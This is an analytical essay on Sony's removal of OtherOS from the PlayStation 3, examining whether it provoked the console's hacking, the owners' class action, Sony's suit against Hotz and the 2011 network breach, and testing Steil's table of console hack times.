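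In July 2010 Hotz gave up on hacking the PlayStation 3 without releasing the firmware he had promised. *Geohot Retiring, PS3 Will Remain Unhackable* (Conley, 2010) quoted his farewell on Twitter: "It was a cool ride, and I learned a lot." He spent that summer cycling through China, according to Kushner.

Hotz lost interest in less than four months, even though he had publicly committed to restoring OtherOS, had already defeated the hypervisor once, and had a large audience waiting. This fits poorly with the claim that Sony's removal of OtherOS drove the later attacks. The removal gave him a new purpose in April, but other people's success eventually brought him back.

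### PS Jailbreak

On 19 August 2010 news spread of PS Jailbreak, a USB device that an Australian retailer was offering for sale. The device exploited a flaw in how GameOS handled USB devices and gave the user control of GameOS's core. It did not use OtherOS or require the buyer to open the console. The sellers advertised homebrew and "backups", a euphemism for copied games. This was the PS3's first real break, 45 months after launch, and it opened the console to both homebrew and piracy.

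Hobbyists soon worked out how the device worked, and by the end of the month they had released a free version called PSGroove. In *Console Hacking 2010*, fail0verflow joked about "over 9000 clones". Sony closed the hole with firmware 3.50, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*, but owners who did not update could still use it.

PS Jailbreak was announced twenty weeks after firmware 3.21. A capable team could probably have developed it in that time, since Hotz needed only about five weeks to defeat the hypervisor. But in the same twenty weeks the company would have had to find the flaw, make the exploit reliable enough to sell, produce stock and recruit retailers. If it started from nothing in April, it would have needed good luck to find the flaw in time. If it started when the Slim came out, it had almost a year, and it may well have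 started even earlier.

A company selling a way to play copied games had a market from the day the PS3 launched, and Sony's treatment of Linux users barely affected its size. A Hackaday reader called cantido argued this, recalling that piracy groups had cracked several earlier consoles. He thought someone would have hacked the PS3 even if Sony had put OtherOS on the Slim with full access to the hardware. Another reader answered that people with the skill to break a console quickly do not usually work in the piracy scene. Cantido asked why, in that case, PS Jailbreak had come out of nowhere.

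The removal could still have contributed indirectly, if hobbyists with a grievance sold their knowledge to the company. The company might also have learned from Hotz's exploit, but he published that in January, before firmware 3.21. His exploit probably helped only a little, because it exposed the hypervisor from within OtherOS, when GameOS was not running, and PS Jailbreak attacked GameOS. A third Hackaday reader thought PS Jailbreak derived from leaked Sony software, which would make it a breach by an insider. He offered no evidence and said he might be confused.

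The dates are consistent with a link between the removal of OtherOS and PS Jailbreak, but commercial piracy alone explains the device well enough. This leaves a considerable gap in the case against Sony's decision, because PS Jailbreak was the first attack that let ordinary owners play copied games.

Pirates usually adapt what hobbyists find, but PS Jailbreak also led hobbyists to borrow from pirates. AsbestOS was available by October 2010, when readers discussed it under *AsbestOS PS3 bootloader released* (2010). It presumably depended on the USB flaw, since no other public exploit would then have let hobbyists start Linux in place of GameOS. According to its developer's comments on Hackaday, it gave Linux access to the 3D hardware, the whole hard disk and a seventh SPE, one more than OtherOS had allowed, though nobody had yet written a proper 3D driver. One owner in the October discussion,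 who had bought his console specifically to run Linux, singled out access to the 3D hardware as important, so he evidently objected to the limits of OtherOS as well as its removal.

### fail0verflow's talk

On 29 December 2010, fail0verflow presented its results in Berlin. The group had found that anyone could calculate the secret keys Sony used to sign software, because Sony had reused a number that should have been random each time. A program signed with those keys would look genuine to the console, so the console's owner could run it without a USB device. The group published the method but not the keys. A member known as pytey told BBC News that Sony could fix the problem only by issuing new hardware.

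Of the attackers, fail0verflow spoke most directly about Sony's removal of OtherOS. "It became a valid target," pytey said. "That was the motivation for us to hack it." An article excerpted in Linux Today's *PlayStation 3 hack* also reported the group's claim that it started on the PS3 only when Sony decided to disable the feature.

But its members did not always mean the same event. In their slides they awarded two mock PlayStation trophies, "Draw Attention!" for leaving OtherOS out of the Slim and "Pissed Off Hackers" for removing it from older consoles. On Hackaday, marcan insisted that the Slim was the root cause. The official abstract for *Console Hacking 2010* placed the first PS3 hacks in 2010, "soon after Sony removed Other OS functionality". If this refers to firmware 3.21, the order is wrong, because Hotz's exploit came first. The order is right only if "removed" refers to the Slim,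 and few people reading a conference programme would have understood it that way.

The dates do fit the motive fail0verflow gave for its own work, though. The talk came nine months after the removal, and pytey said that the team had spent "months" on the work. One member had also written a program to restore Linux, and the group withheld the keys, which would have been very useful to pirates. People who only wanted an excuse for piracy would probably not have done either.

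The removal of OtherOS may have determined when fail0verflow attacked the PS3 more than whether it did. The group's members had worked together since 2008 and had driven much of the homebrew scene on Nintendo's Wii, where by their count a million people used their software. They may have ignored the PS3 before 2010 because they were busy with the Wii, and moved on because it offered few new problems. When fail0verflow turned to the PlayStation 4 in 2015, its first reason was that "hacking consoles is fun after all", and it liked that the machine was hard enough to be interesting. The PS3 would have met that description in any year.

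### Strong security or few attackers

fail0verflow went further than explaining its own motives. On Twitter, according to The Escapist, the group called it inconceivable that security this bad had taken four years to crack. Hotz had said nearly the opposite in January 2010. He called the PS3 a "very secure system", and told The Register that Sony had done well to put all its protection in place from the first day. Apple had added the iPhone's protections over time, which let him study the weaker versions and use what he learned against the stronger ones.

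Both assessments suited the people who made them. Hotz had just beaten the console, so its strength reflected well on him, and fail0verflow wanted to show that OtherOS had kept hackers away. The time the work took is more informative. Hotz defeated the hypervisor with about five weeks of work, when the console had been on sale for 38 months. If one skilled person could do that in 2010, someone could probably have done it in 2007 or 2008, and the most likely reason nobody did is that few such people were trying. This is the best support I know of in the chronology for the idea that OtherOS protected the PS3.

 

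Only successful attackers report how long they took, so the record leaves out anyone who spent a year on the PS3 and failed. GamesIndustry.biz's *Deep Insecurity*, an editorial on fail0verflow's talk, found the group's account over-simplified and idealistic, arguing that plenty of people had been trying to break the console long before Sony removed OtherOS, since modchips are a large business as well as a hobby. If commercial teams were trying and failing for more than three years, the design deserves much of the credit for how long the console remained secure. Later attackers also had their predecessors' results to work from, so their working times are a poor guide to how long the same job would have taken in 2007.

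### Hotz publishes a key

fail0verflow's talk brought Hotz back within days. Using a similar technique, he obtained the key belonging to the first loader, and by 3 January 2011 he had published it. Anyone could now sign a program so that existing consoles would accept it. He told BBC News that he had no wish to sign Sony's own programs and hated the fact that the key enabled piracy. fail0verflow disagreed with the release, which it expected "to make piracy easier without accomplishing anything intrinsically useful".

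Hotz gave several reasons for returning. "What fun is a race if no-one else is running," he told BBC News, and he called the publication "more academic than anything else". SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) quoted a note he published with the key, in which he invited the three console makers to contact him if they wanted their next console to be secure. According to Kushner, he also wanted to restore what Sony had removed.

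Sony's removal of OtherOS cannot fully explain this, because Hotz had already planned to publish such a key. In January 2010 he told BBC News that he would release the console's "root key" once he had finished his work. He did not have the key then, and fail0verflow's discovery later gave him a way to get it.

His disclaimers about piracy deserve little weight by themselves. In January 2011 he admitted to being "scared of being hit with a lawsuit", and Sony sued him on 11 January. Anyone in that position would say he opposed piracy, whether or not he did. His conduct gives the disclaimers some support, since Kushner reported that he wrote code to stop his release from running pirated software. But he also published the key, which let other people do without his code.

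His claim that he enjoyed the challenge is more credible, because it didn't help him in court. He said it in January 2010, before Sony had acted, and again when Kushner interviewed him in June 2011, after the case had ended: "I don't hack because of some ideology. I hack because I'm bored." By then many people saw him as a champion of owners' rights and would have liked a more principled answer.

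fail0verflow's members explained their motives only after they had succeeded, when Sony was already taking legal action against sellers of PS Jailbreak, so there is no earlier statement to compare. Wanting Linux on their own hardware was the most defensible reason they could give, and pytey used it as a defense when he told BBC News that he had stolen nothing and could run whatever he liked on his own machine. We have only their word that they started after Sony removed OtherOS, but AsbestOS is good evidence that at least one of them wanted Linux back.

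## Sony's reasons for the removal, the lawsuits and the attacks on its networks

In its announcement on PlayStation Blog, Sony attributed the removal of OtherOS to "security concerns" and said the change would help owners keep their access to games and films from Sony and its "content partners" on a more secure system. Sony later cited intellectual property and "security vulnerabilities" in an answer on its website. It did not specify the vulnerabilities or name Hotz in either statement, though his exploit had been public for two months when Sony announced the removal.

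### The promise to keep OtherOS

Sony had told owners that it would not remove OtherOS from their consoles. On 22 August 2009, four days after Sony announced the Slim, Geoffrey Levand, a Sony employee who maintained Linux for the PS3, assured a developers' mailing list that on consoles already sold "this feature will not be disabled in future firmware releases". The *Second Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (Hebert, Rivas and Pizzirusso, 2014), a later version of the owners' lawsuit, quotes his message. It also quotes John Koller, Sony's director of hardware marketing in the United States, who said that month that people with earlier models could still change the operating system.

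Levand wrote to the list again on 27 February 2010, a month after Hotz released his exploit. He explained that Sony's management had given him the wording of the assurance, and referred further questions to customer support. Sony announced the removal 29 days later. It had made the promise seven months earlier, before anyone had defeated the hypervisor, though OSnews (2010) complained that the promise was made "only a few weeks ago", perhaps because of this second message. Sony may well have meant it in August 2009. By late February its managers knew about the exploit and let the assurance stand, though Levand may not have known what they were considering.

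### Cost and security as motives

The owners called the security explanation a pretext. They had a legal reason to do so, because Sony argued that its terms of service allowed it to change the console for security. No court ever tested the allegations in their complaint, but some of its material came from people who had worked on the feature.

The best-supported alternative is the cost of maintenance. In a forum message about the Slim, a Sony representative said that every significant hardware change meant updating the software that let Linux use the hypervisor. Sony had dropped OtherOS from the new model, the representative said, to keep its price down. Kai Staats, whose company made Yellow Dog Linux, recalled that nearly every third release of Sony's system software broke something in Linux, and that his company had to work around the problem, often with Levand's help.

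The owners also pointed to Sony's losses on hardware, citing an estimate that the PS3 still cost $348 to make when it sold for $299. Some buyers wanted only a computer. Besides the Air Force, they included a US immigration agency that linked 40 consoles to guess passwords in child-exploitation investigations. A third theory was that IBM had pressed Sony to stop undercutting IBM's Cell servers, which cost about $18,000 each. The complaint supports this theory only with speculation, some of it from a gaming forum.

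These motives explain why the Slim lacked OtherOS better than they explain why firmware 3.21 removed it from older models. Sony had stopped making those models in September 2009, so it no longer had to adapt OtherOS to new parts for them, although it still had to test new firmware. It had already taken its loss on every console it had sold, and disabling Linux would not recover the money. One OSnews reader made much the same argument the day after the announcement, noting that clusters did not need to update and that gamers who also ran Linux still bought games. He concluded that Hotz had frightened Sony.

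The timing supports him. Sony had been losing money on consoles since 2006, but it left OtherOS on older models until two months after an attacker used it to defeat the hypervisor. Cost probably also played a part by making OtherOS easy to give up. Once the Slim lacked the feature, Sony was paying to support something that earned it nothing and that no new customer would receive.

The complaint's argument that OtherOS posed no security risk is weak. The lawyers wrote that nobody could run a copied game under OtherOS, because it blocked access to the graphics chip, and that hackers attacked the PS3 only after the removal. They are probably right about copied games, but Hotz started his attack from OtherOS before Sony removed it. They even quoted a Sony employee, Akira Takase, who acknowledged when the Slim came out that OtherOS could be a security hole, though he thought Sony's precautions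 were strong enough.

### The removal as a response to Hotz

By March 2010 Hotz's exploit was public. Nobody had yet used it to play a copied game, but it let others read the hypervisor's code, and Sony could not know what they would find. If Sony had waited for piracy to appear, it would have acted too late to prevent it.

Removing OtherOS could help Sony limit piracy even though attackers could refuse the update. New games would increasingly require newer firmware, on which an exploit that started from OtherOS would no longer work. A pirate who kept the old firmware would have had to bypass that requirement, either for each new game or for all of them at once.

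However, to stop an attack that few people could carry out, Sony took Linux away from every owner who updated. It gave them four days' notice and no compensation, and researchers could still study the hypervisor on old firmware. The owners' lawyers thought Sony could have banned hacked consoles from the PlayStation Network, as it threatened to do in February 2011, but a ban would have had little effect on someone who played copied games offline. A better option would have been to strengthen the hypervisor against Hotz's method and withdraw OtherOS only if that failed. No public evidence shows whether Sony tried this, or whether software could have stopped an attack that relied on disturbing the memory electrically.

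Sony was right to take the exploit seriously, and removing OtherOS was a defensible precaution on technical grounds. The way Sony removed it was much harder to defend, because it broke an explicit promise and forced owners to choose between two features they had paid for. Sony did this even though Steil had been telling hackers' conferences for years that closing a console creates enemies. The precaution also failed, since PS Jailbreak did not need OtherOS, but Sony could not have known that in March.

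### The owners' class action

Anthony Ventura, a Californian who had paid $499 for his PS3 in 2007, sued Sony's American games company on 27 April 2010, less than four weeks after the update. Other owners filed similar suits, and Judge Richard Seeborg combined them into one case on behalf of buyers across the United States.

In February 2011 Seeborg dismissed all but one of the owners' claims and let them try again. One problem was that they had not identified any promise by Sony to keep OtherOS available. Levand's assurance came closest, but it could not have influenced the five owners who eventually represented the class, because they had all bought their consoles between 2006 and 2008. He dismissed the whole case that December.

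In January 2014, the Ninth Circuit appeals court revived part of the owners' lawsuit in *In re Sony PS3 “Other OS” Litigation* (2014). The judges rejected the claim that Sony had broken a warranty, because Sony had advertised a ten-year life for the console, not for each of its features, and its terms warned that updates "may cause some loss of functionality". But they allowed the owners to argue that Sony's publicity was likely to deceive the public and that they had paid extra for a console that offered both Linux and online play. The judges also accepted that owners could not reasonably have avoided the harm, since refusing the update meant losing access to the PlayStation Network.

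The judges ruled only that the owners' allegations, if true, would support a claim, not that Sony had deceived anyone. Sony continued to deny liability, arguing that its terms permitted the removal and that OtherOS did not matter to the vast majority of buyers. The owners' lawyers questioned seven Sony witnesses and reviewed tens of thousands of pages of its documents, but the case never reached trial, so no court decided why Sony had removed the feature.

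The parties announced a settlement in June 2016. The *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action* (Rivas, Fisher and Pizzirusso, 2016) set out two payments:

- $55 for owners who swore that they had installed Linux and supplied some proof that they had used it;
- $9 for owners who had bought the console intending to use OtherOS, or who said that the update had cost them value or a feature they wanted.

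Both groups also needed their PlayStation Network name and either a receipt or a serial number. Sony set no limit on the total payout, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had taken over the case, refused final approval in early 2017. According to Courthouse News, she objected to how hard it was to claim and to the $2.25 million the lawyers wanted, which was out of proportion to what owners were likely to receive.

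Under the revised deal, Sony put $3.75 million into a fixed fund, and owners could claim with just a PlayStation Network ID. The television station KARE 11 reported a maximum of $65 each. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 8 June 2018 in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*. The settlement covered people in the United States who had bought an older PS3 from an authorised retailer for personal or household use between 1 November 2006 and 1 April 2010, provided they had used OtherOS, known about it, or believed they had lost something. Sony did not admit fault in the settlement.

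The payments came to much less than $65. A reader commenting on *Sony PlayStation 3 ‘Other OS’ Class Action Settlement* (Tassin, 2017) reported a cheque for $10.07 dated November 2018. The easier process let more people claim, but they had to share a limited sum, so an owner who could prove he had used Linux received less than he would have under the rejected deal. According to comments on PlayStation Blog, one European cited EU consumer law to Amazon and, without going to court, received £84, about a fifth of the price of his console, which he kept.

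The number of people who had used OtherOS was never established in eight years of litigation. Sony had sold about 10 million of the older consoles in the United States, and the owners' lawyers guessed in 2016 that "hundreds of thousands" of buyers could claim, including people who had only known about the feature. The payments can be used to check that guess roughly. About $2.48 million remained after the lawyers received $1.25 million and the five named owners received $3,500 each, before administrative costs. If everyone else received $10.07, there were fewer than 250,000 payments. Many of those people may never have installed Linux, and some OtherOS users presumably never claimed.

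### Sony's suit against Hotz

On 11 January 2011, while the owners were suing it, Sony sued the people who had published its secrets. The defendants were Hotz, two members of fail0verflow and up to a hundred people Sony could not yet identify. Sony mainly claimed that they had broken the American law against circumventing copy protection and had accessed a computer without authorisation.

Sony's second claim against Hotz relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Sony argued that Hotz had no right to break into his own console, but no court ever ruled on that claim. The owners were using the same law against Sony, arguing that it had interfered with their consoles. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claim because they had installed the update voluntarily.

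At the end of January a judge ordered Hotz to stop distributing his code and to hand over his equipment. Much of the remaining argument was about whether a California court could hear a case against Hotz, who lived in New Jersey. In March Sony got permission to demand records from his web host and PayPal to show that he had dealings in California. Those records could identify people who had visited his site or donated to him, which extended the dispute to people who might only have read about the hack.

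Sony also took legal action against the hacker Graf Chokolo in Germany. After police searched his home in February 2011, he published his notes on the hypervisor. In his case, at least, the legal action spread the information it was meant to contain.

Sony and Hotz reached an agreement on 31 March and announced it on 11 April. Hotz admitted no wrongdoing and accepted a permanent order not to hack Sony's products or distribute tools for doing so. The settlement gave OtherOS users nothing, and it could not undo the release of a key that thousands of people had already copied.

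### The attacks on Sony's networks

Anonymous, a collection of online activists without formal members or leaders, declared a campaign against Sony at the start of April 2011. Sony and Hotz had already agreed to settle but had not announced it. Participants flooded Sony's websites and the PlayStation Network with traffic to make them unusable. Within days they suspended the attacks on the PlayStation Network because these mostly hurt the customers Anonymous claimed to be defending.

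The evidence ties this campaign to the lawsuits. In its statement, Anonymous gave the legal action against Hotz and Graf Chokolo as its reason and accused Sony of violating the privacy of thousands of people, evidently a reference to the records of visitors to Hotz's site. The removal of OtherOS was at most an indirect cause, since Anonymous left Sony alone for a year afterward but began its campaign within three months of the suit against Hotz.

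A much more serious attack followed between 17 and 19 April, when an intruder broke into the PlayStation Network and took personal details from about 77 million accounts, including names, addresses, dates of birth and scrambled passwords. Sony shut the network down on 20 April but did not tell customers about the theft until 26 April. In early May it disclosed that an intruder had also reached about 24.6 million accounts at Sony Online Entertainment, its division for online computer games. It began restoring the PlayStation Network in mid-May. Later that month it estimated the cost at 14 billion yen, or about $170 million, not counting any compensation from lawsuits.

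The main evidence that the theft was retaliation is its timing and one file. Sony told a committee of the US Congress that the intruder had left a file named "Anonymous" on one of its servers, containing part of the group's slogan. It also said that the flood of traffic might have helped to hide the break-in, but admitted that it did not know whether the people behind the flood had helped the thief or had unwittingly given him cover. Anonymous denied responsibility for the theft, though it could not speak for everyone who used the name. The file does not prove that the thief had any connection to the campaign, because Anonymous was an obvious name to use to mislead investigators.

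Other facts don't settle the motive either. People who want to humiliate a company usually publish the data they steal, and the intruder never did, but nobody has publicly traced a wave of card fraud to the theft. Sony's settlement with Hotz had been public for almost a week when the break-in began, which removed one grievance, although some of his supporters were still angry. Hotz denied any involvement and condemned the theft, but blamed Sony's executives for starting a war on hackers. No one has been publicly convicted of the breach. It may have been retaliation for the lawsuits, ordinary crime or something else, and no direct evidence connects it with the removal of OtherOS.

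As far as Sony's account shows, the breach did not depend on a hacked PlayStation 3. Sony said the intruder had exploited a known flaw in one of its servers, and the British data-protection regulator later fined Sony £250,000, finding that up-to-date software could have prevented the attack. The breach is therefore not evidence of how long allowing Linux can keep a console from being hacked. But people who count it as a consequence of removing OtherOS add about $170 million to the cost of Sony's decision, some 45 times what Sony paid to settle with the owners.

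Several more attacks on Sony followed over the next few years:

| Date | Attack | Who did it | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2011 | Break-ins at Sony Music and Sony Pictures websites | LulzSec, a small hacking group, and others | Possibly the lawsuits, indirectly |
| October 2011 | Logins to about 93,000 accounts with passwords apparently stolen elsewhere | Unknown | Neither |
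| August and December 2014 | Floods of traffic that disrupted the PlayStation Network | Lizard Squad, which also attacked Microsoft's Xbox Live | Neither |
| November 2014 | Theft and destruction of data at Sony Pictures | North Korea, according to the US government | Neither; the apparent motive was a film mocking the country's leader |

LulzSec is the only doubtful case. Some of its members came from Anonymous, and it said it wanted to embarrass Sony. But it also attacked American broadcasters, games companies and government websites that had no connection with OtherOS or Hotz. It got into the Sony Pictures site by typing a database command into a web form, one of the simplest techniques available. By June 2011 it was widely known that Sony's websites were poorly protected and that a successful attack would make the news, which was enough reason for a group that wanted attention to attack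 them.

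## Comparing how long consoles lasted with and without permitted Linux

The attackers could explain only their own behaviour, so comparing the PS3 with devices that never allowed Linux helps to show whether OtherOS had kept other people away. Steil made the best-known comparison, a table he first showed in December 2007 and updated for fail0verflow's talk three years later. According to a transcript from the owners' lawsuit, Chaos Communication Congress' *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), he warned the audience that "Correlation is not causation", but added that he had good statistics.

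### Steil's table

For each device, Steil listed the protection, the time hackers took to break it, what they broke it for and what else the break made possible. These are his rows for home consoles at the end of 2010:

| Console | Year | Protection | Time to break | Hacked for | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | ? | ? | Piracy | None listed |
| GameCube | 2001 | Encrypted start-up | 12 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
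| Xbox | 2001 | Encrypted and signed start-up, signed programs | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | Piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | As the Xbox, plus encrypted programs and memory, a hypervisor and eFuses | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | Leaked keys |
| PS3 | 2006 | As the Xbox, plus encrypted programs, a hypervisor, eFuses and an isolated SPE | 4 years | Homebrew, piracy | Piracy |
| Wii | 2006 | Encrypted start-up | 1 month | Linux | Piracy |

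(An eFuse is a tiny fuse inside a chip. A system update can blow it permanently, so that the console refuses older software. An isolated SPE is one of the Cell's small processors running in a sealed mode, which hides its memory from the rest of the system.)

The full table also covered two handheld consoles, a pay-television receiver and four Apple products. Their times ranged from one day for the iPad to under 12 months for the iPod.

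Steil saw a fairly clear pattern in which consoles with better protection took longer to break, with two exceptions. The GameCube had weak protection but lasted a year, and he thought this was because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox. He attributed the other exception, the PS3, to OtherOS.

He never defined "hacked" or gave a source for the times, but the press repeated them as facts. GamesIndustry.biz, for example, reported that the Xbox 360 had been hacked within a year and the Wii in a month, compared with four years for the PS3.

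### When the clock starts

fail0verflow wanted to show that the PS3's security was poor, but the console's four-year lifetime made it look exceptional. Steil therefore asked the audience to treat the PS3 with Linux as a separate console that nobody had ever hacked, and to time the closed PS3 from when Sony closed it. The slide in *Console Hacking 2010* added "hacked after it was closed" and changed the time to 12 months. Steil said this was about the same as the Xbox 360, which had a similar security system.

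The result depends heavily on which dates one chooses. These are the possible lifetimes in completed months:

| Clock starts | Until PS Jailbreak, August 2010 | Until fail0verflow's talk, December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2006 | 45 | 49 |
| Slim goes on sale, September 2009 | 11 | 15 |
| Firmware 3.21, April 2010 | 4 | 8 |

Steil's figure of 12 months best matches the time between the announcement of the Slim and the first news of PS Jailbreak, which came a year and a day later. But PS Jailbreak was a commercial device for playing copied games. The time from the Slim to the work of fail0verflow, the group that said it was reacting to the loss of Linux, was 15 months.

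From the start, people measured how long the PlayStation 3 had lasted in different ways. When samzenpus (2010) posted news of the talk on Slashdot in *Playstation 3 Code Signing Cracked For Good*, one reader counted over four years from the launch and thought Sony had done well. Another, who had been in the audience, passed on the figure of 12 months "of actual effort". A third counted about half a year from the removal of Linux.

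September 2009 may not be the right starting point even if Steil's theory is correct, because hobbyists who already owned a PS3 could still run Linux on it that month. If losing Linux turns hobbyists into attackers, most of them had no reason to start until April 2010, and the break then took four months, a third of the time it took on the Xbox 360. That seems too fast for a fresh start, so either the attackers were unusually quick or some of the work was already under way. September 2009 is a better starting point if hackers took the Slim as a sign that Sony was giving up on Linux.

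The bigger problem is that restarting the clock assumes what the comparison should test. It excludes the first 34 months by assuming that nobody capable was trying then, but nobody measured whether that was true. Marcan, of fail0verflow, wrote in the same Slashdot discussion that he had yet to meet anyone who had been working on the PS3 before Sony dropped OtherOS and later did "something worth mentioning". His remark doesn't account for anyone who tried and failed.

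Steil's claim that the open PS3 "never" got hacked is also stronger than the dates support. They show only that nobody had hacked it in the 34 months before Sony began to close it, not how much longer it would have lasted if Sony had left it open.

The timing still gives some support to Steil's theory, although it could easily be a coincidence. If Linux were irrelevant and the break were equally likely to come at any point in the PS3's first six years, the chance of it coming in the year after Sony announced the Slim would be one in six.

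### How surprising the PS3's four years are

Steil gave the times that 12 devices lasted, and the PS3 was the only one whose maker permitted Linux. If that permission made no difference and each device was equally likely to last longest, the probability that the PS3 would last longest was 1 in 12, or about 0.08.

Researchers usually require a probability below 0.05 before treating a result as more than chance. With only one Linux device among 12, this test can't give a probability below 0.08, and the result would have been the same if the PS3 had lasted much longer.

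It also leaves out the margin. The PS3 lasted four times as long as its nearest rivals. If every device had the same constant chance of being broken, a device picked in advance would outlast the other 11 by this much only about once in 1,400 tries (taking the iPod's time as 12 months). Those odds overstate the evidence, because the comparison includes devices such as the iPad, which people broke in a day, and the Apple TV, which they broke in two weeks. Nobody would expect either to last as long as a PS3, whatever Apple's attitude to Linux.

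Comparing the PS3 only with similar devices is fairer, but it leaves fewer of them:

- Among the seven games consoles with a time, the PS3 would last longest by chance one time in seven.
- Among the three home consoles of its generation, it would do so one time in three.
- Against the Xbox 360, the only other device with a hypervisor, it would do so half the time. It would last at least four times as long about one time in five.

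So the table can produce an impressive number only by including devices that tell us little about the PS3.

### Protection, popularity and date

Even the Xbox 360 was not a close match. Steil called the two security systems similar, but his fellow speakers spent much of the same talk explaining how much worse Sony's was. The 360's hypervisor checked memory before it ran as a program to guarantee that Microsoft had signed the code, while the PS3's hypervisor let GameOS run any code. The 360 also encrypted its memory, which protected it from attacks like Hotz's. Steil said the PS3 had eFuses, but fail0verflow's comparison listed fuses that prevent downgrading only for the 360. Lecture slides from the University of Arizona match that comparison and present the OtherOS explanation as speculation.

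This supports Steil's argument. If the PS3 was easier to break than the 360 and still lasted almost four times as long, something other than its protection probably kept it safe. fail0verflow judged the PS3 harshly after finding its flaws, and any system looks weak once its flaws are known. But in December 2007, when the PS3 had been on sale for a year, Steil and Domke had already described the 360 as probably the best-protected console so far.

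One Slashdot reader took the opposite view, arguing that the PS3 had closed the easy routes hackers used on other consoles. Doctored saved games did not work on it, he wrote, and its security did not rely on the disc drive, a popular target on the 360 and the Wii. He also praised Sony for not exposing a debugging connector as Microsoft had. Marcan replied that both consoles had one and normally kept it disabled. Marcan did not answer the point about the disc drive, which is the most important of the three because pirates could get into the 360 through the drive alone.

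Popularity matters too, since a console with more owners attracts more hackers and more customers for modchips. fail0verflow put sales of the Wii at 73 million by the end of 2010, the highest of the three, and some of the best console hackers were working on it. Nintendo did not permit Linux on the GameCube, but by Steil's own account that weakly protected console lasted a year because hackers preferred another machine released at about the same time. The PS3 went on sale in the same month as the Wii, so hackers' preference for the Wii may explain why the PS3 lasted.

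Differences in release date complicate any attempt to enlarge the sample. Steil thought hackers were breaking into devices faster by 2010 because more people had taken up hacking. Later, hobbyists had less reason to bother with consoles. Almost seven years after the Wii came out, fail0verflow noted in *The future of console homebrew (and a shot of Espresso)* that a $25 Raspberry Pi, a tiny open computer, was roughly as powerful as a Wii. So it would not be fair to compare a locked console from 2013 that lasted four years with one from 2006.

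Adding a second console with permitted Linux would improve the test. Steil's table includes the PlayStation 2, for which Sony had sold a Linux kit, but Steil did not say how long it lasted. It is also the only console that he marked as hacked purely for piracy in the final version.

### Whether piracy was a side effect

Steil also concluded from the table that hackers wanted Linux or homebrew and that piracy was only a side effect. The PlayStation 2 row contradicts this, and he made an exception for it in his December 2010 talk. The PS3 doesn't clearly fit either. His blog post, *Playstation 3 Hacking*, listed piracy as the motive and homebrew as the side effect. In the talk, he listed both as motives and said he would let fail0verflow argue about it.

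The main dispute under his post was about the Xbox 360 disc-drive hack, which he had left out. Reports from the time confirm that this hack came first and had nothing to do with Linux. In March 2006, four months after the American launch (Softpedia, 2006), a team showed a copied racing game running on a 360 with an altered drive. Engadget's *Xbox 360 DVD firmware hacked* (2006) explained that the console would still run only signed, unmodified programs, so anyone who wanted Linux would have to wait.

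The team kept its software private. According to HITB's *XBOX 360 Firmware Hack Confirmed, Videos Follow*, it said that it "advocates hacking, not piracy". Someone else released a working version two months later. In Hackaday's *Xbox 360 DVD firmware hack* (2006), the writer regretted that this had happened before anyone could run homebrew, and feared that homebrew would lose momentum "now that the bootleggers have what they want". If pirates depended on hobbyists to open the console, as Steil believed, it is hard to see what the homebrew developers would have lost.

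Domke was right that this was technically a separate hack. It fooled only the test for original discs, whereas the later hack that Steil counted took control of the hypervisor. One reader claimed the later hack relied on the altered drive. Domke answered that the drive was only the most convenient method, because a user could also swap the discs by hand. He accepted that Steil could perhaps add a row for the drive.

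But leaving the drive hack out makes Steil's second conclusion true almost by definition. If a device counts as hacked only when people can run their own code on it, the table excludes any hack that only lets people play copied games, so most of the hacks that remain look like the work of hobbyists. One of fail0verflow's speakers openly applied the same rule. He said that the 360's drives were completely hacked and that he could have marked the whole console as broken, but that the group didn't care about piracy.

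Two other rows have similar problems. It is unclear which event the Wii's figure of one month refers to. According to The Register's *Nintendo Wii hack opens door to homebrew games* (2007), before that hack hobbyists could run only GameCube programs on the Wii, in a compatibility mode without the Wii's own controllers. Perhaps Steil was counting Linux in that mode. fail0verflow's speaker said that chips for the disc drive had let people play pirated games almost from the beginning, and that it took a year to break the Wii fully. Linux first ran on it natively in February 2008, according to a developers' announcement that Make magazine passed on.

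The original Xbox is harder to classify. The Register's *Xbox hackers take legal advice followed by an early bath* (2002) identified the first working modchip as the Xtender, which appeared in May 2002, about six months after launch. Steil's figure of four months presumably refers to an earlier discovery. ZDNet's *High-tech piracy* reported that the chip was supposed to play illegal copies. But nobody could yet copy an Xbox disc, according to Hackaday's *How the Xbox Was Hacked* (2018), and buyers mainly used modchips to play games they had legally imported from other regions, a motive for which Steil had no category.

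Separating the two kinds of break gives a different picture of the three rival consoles:

| Console | Steil's time | Copied games | Owners' own code with full use of the console |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | 12 months | 6 months, through the disc drive | 12 months, by Steil's count |
| Wii | 1 month | Soon after launch, through the disc drive | About 13 months |
| PS3 | 4 years | 45 months, through PS Jailbreak | 45 months, through PS Jailbreak |

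The second and third columns are not equally reliable. The Wii figure is based on a demonstration, and ordinary owners had to wait a little longer for homebrew. Xbox 360 owners may have had to wait much longer. One of Steil's readers wrote that homebrew became practical on the 360 only in late 2009 or early 2010, and then only on a limited number of machines. If that is right, everyday homebrew took about four years to become practical on the 360, whose maker never offered Linux.

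The record favours Steil's critics on the order of events, because people could play copied games on the 360 and the Wii well before they could run their own code with full access. It does not support the anonymous modder John's claim that almost all hacks were for piracy. Taking over the 360's hypervisor was far more work than pirates needed to do once the drive accepted copies, and Domke believably describes that work as a homebrew project. Hobbyists therefore probably did much of the hardest work, as Steil thought, but pirates often didn't need to wait for them to finish it.

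That is a problem for the idea that OtherOS protected the PS3, since pirates gained nothing from permitted Linux. As a Hackaday reader pointed out, Windows lets people run any program they like, and they still crack the copy protection on commercial software. Pirates got into the other two consoles within months but took nearly four years with the PS3, so its design must have contributed to the delay, most likely because it had no easy route through the disc drive.

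Linux could still have helped protect the PS3 indirectly. With the drive route closed, pirates would have had to attack the system software, and they had few hobbyist discoveries to start from. PS Jailbreak shows that a commercial team could eventually succeed at this, but it doesn't show whether one could have done so in 2007.

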